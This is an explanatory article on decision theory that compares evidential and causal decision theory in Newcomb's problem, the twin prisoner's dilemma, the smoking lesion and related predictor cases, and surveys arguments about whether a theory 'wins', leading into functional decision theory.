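# Decision theories that win against predictors: functional and updateless decision theory

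## Newcomb's problem and the two standard decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will bring. The main theories agree in most ordinary cases but disagree in predictor problems, where the payoffs depend on a prediction of what the agent will choose. (These are also called Newcomb-like problems, after the two-box puzzle that began the debate.) Philosophers have mostly debated two theories of such cases. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that gives the highest expected utility conditional on her taking it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act whose causal effects give the highest expected utility, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Proponents of two newer theories, functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), claim that followers of EDT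 and CDT do needlessly badly in some predictor problems, and that a single rule could do well in all of them.

### Two boxes and a predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box, A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps whatever is inside. Before she arrived, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. If it predicted that she would take only box B, it put $1,000,000 in that box. If it predicted that she would take both, it left box B empty. The predictor has now gone. The agent knows all of this, and she knows that the predictor is reliable. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the paper that sets out FDT, uses a predictor whose past forecasts were 99% correct.

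| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, thought up the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party, through a mathematician who knew them both. Nozick (1969) first discussed it in print, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports that Nozick found people almost evenly split, with many on each side thinking the other side silly, and that in a 2020 survey 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

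The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists conditions that the puzzle needs but short versions omit. The predictor belongs to the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and she may change her mind. She cares only about the money from this one occasion. Finally, nothing she knows about herself should alter her estimate of how likely the forecast is to be right, given either choice. Suppose she is a graduate student in philosophy, the predictor asked her only whether she was one, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can then infer that box B is empty before deciding, and the problem is no longer Newcomb's. Nozick added the condition that if the agent randomises her choice, the predictor leaves box B empty.

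### Expected utility, computed two ways

Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Here, each extra dollar adds one unit of utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

The probabilities have to depend on the act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The two theories differ on what kind of dependence an agent should consider.

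EDT uses conditional probability. The probability of a state *s* given an act *a*, written P(*s* | *a*), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of *a*. It measures how strongly the agent should expect *s* on learning that she does *a*. With *u*(*a*, *s*) for the utility of doing *a* when *s* obtains, an EDT agent maximises

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), summed over all states *s*.

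Conditional probability reflects any correlation between two things, whatever the reason for it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, even though the first toss has no effect on the second. CDT therefore replaces conditioning with intervention, for which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the usual notation. Arrows in a graph run from each cause to its effects, and each variable has a probability that depends only on its direct causes. The operation do(*a*) sets the act to *a* and removes every arrow leading into the act, so the change affects only what is downstream. For example, a falling barometer needle is evidence of a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down learns nothing about the weather.

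For a single choice, let a hidden state *s* influence both the act *a* and the outcome *o*. The joint probability is P(*s*) × P(*a* | *s*) × P(*o* | *s*, *a*). Intervening on the act deletes the middle factor, which carried the influence of the state on the act, and leaves P(*s*) × P(*o* | *s*, *a*). The state keeps the probability it had before. A CDT agent accordingly maximises

U(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), summed over states *s* that the act cannot influence.

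Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that the two theories differ in how the act affects the agent's belief about the hidden state. Evidential decision theory weights each state by P(*s* | *a*), while causal decision theory weights it by P(*s*).

That one change reverses the answer to Newcomb's problem. With a 99% accurate predictor, the EDT agent computes

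V(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and takes one box. The CDT agent has some probability *p* that the million is already in box B, and her choice cannot alter it. She computes

U(one-box) = *p* × $1,000,000

U(two-box) = *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

and takes both, since two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever *p* may be. She need not expect to find the million. A two-boxer who trusts the predictor should bet that box B is empty, as Robert Stalnaker remarked in 1972 in a letter that Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, later published. On his view she has no reason to regret her choice, because the other choice would have changed the fair odds on that bet and left the contents of the box as they were.

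A short form of the causal argument needs no probabilities. One act dominates another if, with the state of the world held fixed, it is better in some states and worse in none. Two-boxing is better in both columns of the table above, so it dominates one-boxing. Readers of Scientific American (1974) objected that this reasoning assumes the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and that the contents of box B are not. They were right that dominance arguments can fail, as the student's argument for not studying did.

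Dominance reasoning therefore requires that the states be independent of the act, but the two theories require different kinds of independence. Evidential decision theory requires that the act provide no evidence about the state, while causal decision theory requires only that the act not cause it. Studying for an exam both helps cause a pass and is evidence of one, so neither theory accepts a dominance argument for not studying. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence about the contents of box B but doesn't cause them. Dominance is therefore a poor way to decide between the theories, because applying it to Newcomb's problem already assumes that a finished prediction should be held fixed while the act varies.

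### How good the predictor has to be

Readers often blame the strangeness of the case on the predictor's near-perfection, but the conflict survives a very poor predictor. Let the predictor be right with probability R, whichever act the agent takes. EDT favours one box when

R × $1,000,000 > (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. Moving the terms in R to the left gives R × $2,000,000 > $1,001,000, and so

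R > 1/2 + 1,000/2,000,000 = 50.05%.

The predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) gives the general threshold as (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the threshold would rise to 55%. The predictor can also be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other, since only the average of the two accuracies matters.

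Nozick thought the conflict would vanish well above that level, presuming that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60% of the time. Neal, himself a two-boxer, thinks Nozick misjudged people. At 60% accuracy, an EDT agent still expects $600,000 from taking one box and $401,000 from taking both. The low threshold also weakens the complaint that the problem is science fiction. Employers guess whether a recruit will be trustworthy and parents guess what their children are up to, and Everitt and colleagues note that such guesses are seldom perfect but often much better than random.

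### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

The prisoner's dilemma, a more familiar puzzle, has the same structure. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Neither can affect the other's choice, but both know that they reason alike. A CDT agent defects because doing so earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation is strong evidence that her twin is cooperating.

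Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. He described each prisoner's situation in three statements: (1) I can take a thousand dollars or leave it; (2) I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it; (3) I get the million if and only if the other prisoner does not take his thousand. In Newcomb's problem, the first two statements are identical, and the third is that I get the million if and only if it is predicted that I do not take my thousand.

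Lewis then closed the gap by removing inessential features from the idea of a prediction. The choice must not be able to affect the prediction, but the prediction can come before, during or after the choice. A process whose result could justify a forecast is enough, even if nobody makes the forecast. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the chooser in a replica of the predicament and watching what the replica does. For each prisoner, the most readily available replica is the other prisoner, who faces the same choice. The other prisoner's decision therefore serves as the prediction, and each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem.

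The low accuracy threshold matters to this argument because most partners in crime are poor copies of each other. Lewis concedes that if the likeness falls below that threshold, the theories don't conflict and everyone should defect. The equivalence seems secure for psychological twins, but for strangers it depends on whether each has good reason to treat his own choice as evidence about the other's, which is open to doubt. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, whom Neal quotes, holds that no real-life case proposed so far is a true Newcomb problem, and he challenges his opponents to explain how a rational person could come to have the conditional probabilities that such a problem requires.

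The equivalence favours neither theory. Lewis, a convinced two-boxer, used it to conclude that a prisoner should defect even against a perfect copy of himself. Someone who finds cooperation between twins obviously sensible can use it to conclude that she should take one box.

### The smoking lesion and the rise of causal decision theory

EDT looks more profitable in these cases, but the smoking lesion problem is the standard case against it. The problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion causes both the cancer and a love of smoking. Fatal cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

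The CDT agent smokes because she enjoys it and smoking cannot change whether she has the lesion. The EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has it. If smokers in her world always have the lesion and abstainers never do, her expected payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. She would abstain even if the correlation were much weaker. Since the lesion raises the risk of cancer by 98 percentage points, she abstains whenever smoking raises the probability that she has the lesion by a little over 0.1 percentage points or more.

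Most philosophers find this absurd, because she gives up a pleasure to avoid bad news without changing the facts behind it. Since smoking does cause cancer in reality, Everitt and colleagues prefer a version in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to stroke a kitten.

This objection to EDT is disputed. Ellery Eells, a philosopher of science, offered the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent who notices her own craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. An EDT agent who reasons this way smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same reasoning leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They also call the lesion problem "badly confused", since in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation that deters them would not exist. They still include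 the problem because it played a large historical role.

Common-cause cases of this type have been part of CDT from the start. Stalnaker's 1972 letter describes a man who wonders whether smoking causes cancer or whether a single genetic tendency causes both. Stalnaker proposed weighing each outcome by the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do this, that would happen", instead of by the conditional probability. He wrote that treating mere evidence as a reason for acting would be the behaviour of an ostrich. The proposal became widely known through Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a 1976 discussion paper published in 1978. They distinguished an act's value as news, V, from its power to bring about what the agent wants, U, and argued that U is the genuine expected utility.

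Lewis's *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) presents his own version, which does not use probabilities of conditionals. The states in his formula are "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The two that matter in Newcomb's problem are that the million is in box B whatever she does and that it is absent whatever she does. Weighting these by their unconditional probabilities gives the CDT formula above.

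### The combination that earns most

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion, and we score her by her average winnings. Let *c* be the average value of her chance of escaping cancer. That chance depends only on the lesion, so *c* is the same whether or not she smokes.

| Choices | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Total | Standard theory that yields both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
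| One-box and smoke | $990,000 | *c* + $1,000 | *c* + $991,000 | none |
| One-box and abstain | $990,000 | *c* | *c* + $990,000 | EDT |
| Two-box and smoke | $11,000 | *c* + $1,000 | *c* + $12,000 | CDT |
| Two-box and abstain | $11,000 | *c* | *c* + $11,000 | none |

The agent who earns the most takes one box and smokes, but neither EDT nor CDT in its usual form produces that agent. Causal theorists grant that one-boxers end up richer but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. Lewis recalls in *Why Ain'cha Rich* that one-boxers like to taunt them with this fact. Gibbard and Harper went further and argued that no rational agent could consistently both one-box and smoke. Others have tried to build a rule that does both, including Vinci (1988), in *Objective chance, indicative conditionals and decision theory*, and later the proponents of FDT, who distinguish a predictor that models the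 agent's reasoning from a lesion that does not. Any such rule has to treat the two cases differently, even though an agent's choice can neither change a finished prediction nor remove a lesion from her arteries.

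## What it means for a decision theory to win

Proponents of FDT count it against both EDT and CDT that neither leads an agent to the most profitable combination, one-boxing and smoking. Their reasoning rests on a general argument, in which T stands for whichever theory they are defending:

1. In some predictor problem, followers of T earn more on average than followers of a rival theory, and everyone can foresee this before choosing.
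2. The problem does not penalise the rival theory as such. Payoffs depend on what the predictor expects agents to do, whatever theory leads them to do it.
3. If followers of one theory foreseeably earn more than followers of another in a problem that penalises neither as such, the first theory is the better guide to choosing in that problem.
4. Therefore T is the better guide in that problem.

This is the argument from winning. One-boxers make a version of it for EDT with the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Premise 2 excludes rigged problems, such as one in which a mind reader pays a million dollars only to followers of EDT. Premises 1 and 3 are more problematic, because philosophers disagree about how to count earnings and whether high earnings are a sign of good choices.

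Applied to one problem at a time, the argument favours EDT in Newcomb's problem and CDT in the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person could outdo both theories by following CDT on some days and EDT on others, and they think this casts doubt on both. Someone who switches needs a rule for choosing between the theories in a problem she has never seen, and once she spells out that rule, it is the theory she really follows. Merely remembering which theory did better in each known case won't help her with the next problem. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to have found a single rule that beats both theories without special adjustments. They don't claim to have discovered that an agent can beat both, which Gibbard and Harper already knew.

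Preston Greene makes a similar demand in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). He holds that the money evidentialists win by one-boxing does not vindicate EDT, because their success does not carry over to other cases. He wants philosophers to choose a decision theory by how well its followers do across cases, not by how closely it fits some prior account of expected utility.

### Three ways to count the winnings

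"Earns more" can mean several things. Suppose half of a large population facing Newcomb's problem follows EDT and takes one box, while the other half follows CDT and takes both. The predictor is right about 99% of each group, so half of the opaque boxes contain the million.

One way to compare one-boxing and two-boxing is to average the earnings of the people who actually chose each. Statisticians write this as E(U | A = *a*), the expected utility among people who chose *a*. A second way is to leave every box as the predictor filled it and ask what people would have earned if their act alone had been different, which is written E(U(*a*)). A third way is to change people's decision theory before the predictor studies them and ask what they would earn then. That last answer depends on whether the predictor's forecasts change along with the theory.

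| What varies | One box (EDT) | Both boxes (CDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: average of those who actually chose each | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The act alone, with the boxes as filled | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The theory, with forecasts that follow it | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The theory, with forecasts that stay the same | $500,000 | $501,000 |

An EDT agent already chooses by the first comparison and a CDT agent by the second, so judging the theories by either one assumes an answer to the dispute. In the work described next, Sjölander objects that both comparisons are between acts and so cannot rank the theories that lead people to act.

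### Scoring a theory by what would happen if people adopted it

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, develops the third comparison. He complains that decision theorists often call one theory better than another without defining good performance. He measures performance from the viewpoint of a policy-maker who can influence how people decide, perhaps through education or regulation, and who wants the highest average utility. Let D be the decision theory an agent follows, and let U(*d*) be the utility she would get if an outside intervention set D to *d*. The score of theory *d* is E(U(*d*)), the average of U(*d*) over the population.

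To apply the measure to Newcomb's problem, he writes an equation for each variable that makes it depend on its causes. The act A is 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing. The prediction Y is 1 if the predictor expects two-boxing and 0 otherwise. G covers everything else the predictor relies on, such as age, sex or education. With *x* for the small prize and *z* for the large one, the agent's utility is

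U = *x*A + *z*(1 − Y).

The act cannot influence the prediction, but the decision theory may, because a predictor who watches someone's eye movements, body language or neural activity may detect how she makes decisions. It follows that

E(U(*d*)) = *x* × P(A(*d*) = 1) + *z* × (1 − P(Y(*d*) = 1)),

where A(*d*) and Y(*d*) are the act and the prediction that would result from setting the theory to *d*.

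CDT agents take both boxes, so CDT scores *x* + *z*(1 − P(Y(CDT) = 1)). EDT agents take one box if the predictor is accurate enough, so EDT scores *z*(1 − P(Y(EDT) = 1)). Let Δ be the amount by which adopting CDT in place of EDT raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction:

Δ = P(Y(CDT) = 1) − P(Y(EDT) = 1).

Subtracting one score from the other gives

E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = *x* − *z*Δ,

so CDT wins when Δ < *x*/*z*. With the usual prizes, *x*/*z* is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. CDT wins only if adopting it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing.

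This condition agrees with the earlier accuracy threshold. Suppose the predictor is right about both CDT and EDT agents with probability R. She expects two-boxing from CDT agents with probability R and from EDT agents with probability 1 − R, so Δ = R − (1 − R) = 2R − 1. EDT wins when 2R − 1 > 0.001, which means R > 50.05%.

The agreement depends on the predictor staying accurate when people change their theory. A predictor might look only at age, in a population where the old mostly take one box and the young mostly take both, and be right 90% of the time. An EDT agent who considers only the population averages will take one box, since one-boxers find the million 80 percentage points more often than two-boxers. But converting everyone to EDT wouldn't change their ages, so the predictor would fill the same boxes. Δ is then zero and CDT scores $1,000 higher. An EDT agent who knew her own age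 and how the predictor worked would also take both boxes, but Sjölander's EDT agents weigh averages for the whole population. Premise 1 of the argument from winning can therefore be true if we average over actual one-boxers but false if we ask what adopting the theory would achieve.

Sjölander also proves that CDT always scores at least as well as EDT if each theory's followers have correct beliefs about the quantities they need and the theory affects their utility only through the act they choose. EDT can therefore outscore CDT only when at least one of these assumptions fails. Under the same assumptions, Sjölander's own personal decision theory (PDT) scores at least as well as any theory. A PDT agent chooses the act that maximises her own utility instead of the population's average. If smoking suits 60% of people and abstaining suits the rest, CDT agents with correct beliefs about the average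 all smoke and 40% of them regret it, whereas each PDT agent does what suits her.

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because the theory also affects the agent's winnings through the prediction. That is how EDT can beat CDT there. PDT agents take both boxes and do no better than CDT agents. (Sjölander's text at this point names "CDT or EDT" as the theories that lead to two-boxing, but his equation and appendix have CDT and PDT.)

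His comparison also assumes that the predictor responds in the same way to any two theories that lead everyone to the same act. Every theory that always takes one box then earns the same score, so Newcomb's problem cannot show that FDT is better than EDT. A theory that randomises might do slightly better than either. Let *p* be the chance of two-boxing and *q*(*p*) the chance that the predictor expects it. The score is then *xp* + *z*(1 − *q*(*p*)). If *q*(*p*) were *p*², for example, the best policy would be to take both boxes 0.05% of the time, which would add 25 cents to the one-boxer's average. This gain disappears under Nozick's condition that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises.

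A policy-maker's score ranks theories by how good they are to teach, but the best theory to teach may not be the correct account of which acts are rational. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of conflating the two. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which defines success, from a decision procedure, which is a method for achieving it. In chess, the criterion is checkmating the other player first, and the procedure includes rules such as not bringing out the queen too early. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria for judging acts. If FDT's main support is that people who follow it do well over their lives, it is a decision procedure, and he thinks it is odd to treat it as a rival to CDT and EDT.

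He adds that the best decision procedure depends on the environment. For example, if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, nobody should want their child to follow it. In ordinary life, the best procedure would be a set of rough rules unlike any of these theories. He proposes instead using CDT to evaluate everything, including character as well as acts. One could then say that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act, even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be.

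Part of this criticism applies more to the argument's proponents than to the argument itself. Sjölander defines clearly what the score ranks, and the definition covers the surroundings because it includes how the predictor responds. But a causal theorist can accept every result and still deny premise 3.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, raises a related ambiguity in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Among people whose blackmailer will ruin them unless they make a single payment of $1, followers of CDT pay and do far better than followers of FDT, who refuse. But blackmailers who can recognise FDT agents rarely threaten them, so followers of FDT may do better overall. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for lifetime success should count this benefit, but he denies that it makes refusing sensible for someone who is already being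 blackmailed.

Abram Demski, a defender of UDT, proposed another measure in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He would score an agent by expected utility under the beliefs she held before learning anything about her situation, which removes the vagueness in "gets the most utility". MacAskill had objected that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then found that she prefers hummus, would score best on this measure by choosing avocado. Demski answered that the measure applies to whole rules for responding to evidence. Under her old beliefs, the rule "choose whichever I turn out to like" scores higher than "choose avocado whatever I learn".

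### Whether two-boxers were ever offered the million

The standard causal reply attacks premise 3. In *Why Ain'cha Rich*, Lewis denies that two-boxers had any choice about the million. When they chose, the opaque box was almost always empty, so the most they could take home was $1,000, and they took it. One-boxers almost always had $1,001,000 in front of them and left $1,000 behind. They are richer because the predictor offered them better options. Lewis says the predictor "pre-rewards" one-boxing, to avoid suggesting that the choice causes the money to be there.

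Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), traces this reply to Gibbard and Harper, notes that Lewis and James Joyce (1999) endorsed it, and supports it with a variant he calls Bluecomb. An observer, who occasionally gets someone's eye colour wrong, fills the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and receives $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and receives $1,000. Blue is far richer, but nobody would conclude that he chose well, since he could have had another $1,000 every month. Now suppose that Newcomb's predictor scans the agent's brain and fills the box if she finds a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells argues that one-boxers are richer for the same reason Blue is, since only people with the property get the chance to win a million.

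Wells also points out that one argument for one-boxing begs the question. Its premises are that one-boxing has the higher expected return and that rational agents choose the option with the highest expected return. But "expected return" here is the quantity that EDT maximises, so the second premise assumes EDT. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is that they choose more rationally. Bluecomb is his counterexample to that inference.

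According to Wells, comparing earnings shows who chose well only when the agents had equal opportunities. His Coin Toss case meets this condition. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and an agent may take the box free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it free gain $1,000 a time on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. The poorer group chose badly, because both groups found the cheque equally often.

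FDT's proponents reply that eye colour is a poor analogy for a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent who wants the million only needs to take one box predictably, and that having no say over one's decision procedure is different from having no say over one's act. On Sjölander's measure, Δ is zero in Bluecomb because converting Green to a different decision theory would not change the colour of his eyes. Converting a two-boxer before the scan might well change what the scan detects, in which case Δ is large. Causal theorists can grant all this. They agree that it would pay to become a one-boxer before the scan, and even to bind oneself to one-boxing, but they deny that someone who has already been scanned has any reason to give up $1,000.

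Lewis did not think the causal reply would persuade evidentialists. He would have liked both sides to agree that a good enough predictor can always arrange for rational people to end up poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor who announces that she will leave a million only for people she expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. The announcement is self-defeating. If taking one box is irrational, one-boxers can expect the million and two-boxers cannot, which makes one-boxing rational by EDT's standard. If taking both is irrational, two-boxers can expect the million, and two-boxing becomes rational. If the choices are tied, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Taking both is then better by $1,000, so the choices are not tied. An evidentialist therefore cannot be in the two-boxer's position of being certain beforehand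 that the choice she considers irrational will earn more. She can consistently regard her wealth as a sign of good sense, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

Causal and evidential theorists reach a standoff because they disagree about what to hold fixed when comparing people's winnings. A fair comparison should match people in every respect that their choices make no difference to. For a causal theorist, this includes the contents of the box, and among people whose boxes have the same contents, two-boxers always get $1,000 more. For an evidential theorist, the contents vary with the choice, so matching people by contents removes the difference she wants to compare. Applying the principle requires first deciding what a choice makes a difference to, which is what the two sides disagreed about originally.

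Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, argues in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019) that the causal reply conflicts with a common judgement about a well-known type of case in the philosophy of free will. Someone is about to decide, and a hidden bystander stands ready to force her to act in a certain way if she shows any sign of deciding otherwise. She chooses that act unprompted, and the bystander does nothing. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that she had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this cannot also say that two-boxers had no opportunity to win the million. A natural way to see the connection is that the bystander, like the predictor, responds to an early sign of the choice. We say she lacked an alternative because we consider how he would have responded to a different sign. By the same reasoning, if a two-boxer had been going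 to take one box, she would have found it full. The argument does not affect causal theorists who are unpersuaded by the free-will cases.

Other causal theorists want to keep some link between rationality and money. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents a debate between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer concludes that rational people are distinguished by the wealth they create over the long run, not the wealth they end up with. A two-boxer leaves each round $1,000 richer than if she had taken only one box, however little that box contained. For the link to hold, Gallow's two-boxer has to adopt a new causal theory of choice.

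### A test with equal opportunities

If unequal opportunities make the comparison in Newcomb's problem unfair, a better test would give everyone the same opportunities and still distinguish between the two theories. Wells believes he has found such a test, and that followers of EDT do worse on it.

His Newcomb Coin Toss begins like the Coin Toss. A fair coin puts the $6,000 cheque or the $4,000 bill in the box, and the agent may later buy the box for $3,000 or take it free. A predictor then forecasts whether the agent will buy. She turns a light on if the box has the cheque and she expects the agent to take it free. She turns the light off if the box has the bill and she expects the agent to buy. In the other two cases, she tosses a second coin to decide. The agent may look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

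An EDT agent who has seen the light will pay $3,000 for a box she could take for free. Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and she buys, the predictor must have expected her to, and in that case the light would be on only if the box contained the cheque. If she takes the box for free, the chance that it contains the cheque is only two in three. The other entries in the table follow in the same way.

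| When she chooses | Average result if she buys | Average result if she takes it free |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the light on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| After seeing the light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Without looking, before any fee | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |

Whatever the light shows, buying is better news for the EDT agent. But before she looks, she would much rather take the box free, because without the light her choice is no evidence about the box's contents. She can foresee that looking will lead her to buy, at an average loss of $2,000. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent takes the box free whether or not she looks, because the contents are already settled and buying costs $3,000. She gains $1,000 on average.

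Wells had considered a simpler case in which the agent can look inside Newcomb's opaque box, or pay to choose without looking. With a 90% accurate predictor, an EDT agent would pay up to $799,000 not to look. EDT agents still end up richer than CDT agents in that case, because the predictor gives them better boxes. In the Newcomb Coin Toss, the predictor arrives too late to affect the box. Wells concludes that EDT agents are poorer there because they choose badly, and he abandons EDT.

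An evidentialist might answer that her agents earn less only because they cannot bind themselves to a plan. If they could commit at the start to look and then take the box without paying, they would do so and match the CDT agents. Wells replies that CDT agents cannot bind themselves either and still earn more, so this inability does not explain the gap. He accepts the weaker principle that a bad result counts against no theory if none can avoid it without binding, but CDT avoids the bad result here without binding.

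Ahmed's *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) replies that Wells has not described a decision problem in which his main claim holds. According to Ahmed, four problems can be constructed from Wells's example, and in each of them followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT, though they typically have better opportunities. He also offers his own case, in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities for money as followers of EDT but end up poorer.

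One part of Wells's description is delicate. His EDT agent must know at the first stage that she will buy if she looks, yet at the second stage she must still treat her choice between buying and not buying as fresh evidence about what the predictor expected. If she is already nearly sure that she will buy, she is nearly sure that the predictor expected it, and in that case a lit lamp nearly guarantees the cheque. Whether taking the box free would still be bad news then depends on her trusting the predictor just as much if she did the opposite of what she expected of herself. Wells must assume that she would, despite what she knows about herself. Newcomb's problem requires the same assumption, which proponents of the tickle defence deny.

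### Selling boxes to causal decision theorists

Evidentialists have looked for the reverse case, in which CDT agents lose money they were free to keep. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a much simpler one than Wells's. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has already predicted what the buyer will do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

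A box that someone buys contains $3 only if the seller failed to foresee the purchase, which happens 25% of the time. Its expected value is 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so anyone who pays $1 for it loses 25 cents on average. An EDT agent makes this calculation and doesn't buy a box.

A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy the first box and the second. She can't have expected both, so *p*₁ + *p*₂ is at most 1, and at least one of the two is no more than 1/2. The corresponding box contains $3 with probability at least 1/2. By CDT's formula it is worth at least $1.50, so he pays $1 for it, whatever he believes about the seller's prediction. Yet he also knows that people who buy boxes from her, as he is about to do, lose money on average.

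Lewis replied to the taunt that two-boxers are poor because riches were never available to them. That reply does not fit this case well, because a buyer can decline and keep all his money, whatever the seller predicted. If we score each theory by how people who adopted it would fare, CDT scores −$0.25 and EDT scores $0.

A causal theorist can still correctly point out that declining is never the best available act. The seller expects at most one purchase, so at least one box always contains $3, and a buyer who finds his box empty could have made $2 by choosing the other. A person who declines is probably passing up two full boxes. This makes the problem different from an ordinary bad bet. But a buyer can't use this information, because the seller has probably predicted whichever box he picks and left it empty.

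Another defence is to let the buyer revise his beliefs as he deliberates. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Joyce's version of this, in which a CDT agent takes account of what he expects himself to do and reconsiders until he is indifferent between the acts he still regards as possible. Here he would end up equally inclined towards the two boxes. But each would seem worth at least $1.50, so he would still buy one.

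The buyer does better if he lets a coin choose the box. As long as the seller cannot foresee how it lands, the buyer gets a full box at least half the time and makes at least 50 cents on average. But CDT gives him no reason to pay for the coin, because in his deadlock he already expects to make that much from either box without it. A seller who could tell that he was going to randomise could also leave both boxes empty, much as Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises.

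Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier stage to turn the average loss into a certain one. In the version described in Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices*, the buyer can first pay 20 cents to avoid the offer. A CDT agent expects that if he sees the offer, he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He is now certain to be poorer, although he could have kept all his money by refusing the fee and then refusing both boxes. Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book, a series of choices over time that the agent's theory recommends individually but that together guarantee a loss.

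The obvious defence of CDT is that the buyer loses only because he cannot bind himself to refuse the boxes later. Evidentialists defended EDT the same way in the Newcomb Coin Toss, and Wells rejected that defence because the CDT agents could not bind themselves either and still came out ahead. EDT agents who face the two-stage offer also cannot bind themselves, yet they keep their money. A causal theorist who relies on Wells's argument against EDT therefore cannot use this defence for CDT.

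## Choosing the output of one's decision function

An agent who takes one box and also smokes needs a reason to treat a predictor differently from a lesion. FDT provides one by having her imagine a different output of her decision function when she compares her options, where a CDT agent would imagine a different physical act. Her decision function is the mapping she carries out from beliefs, goals and observations to an act.

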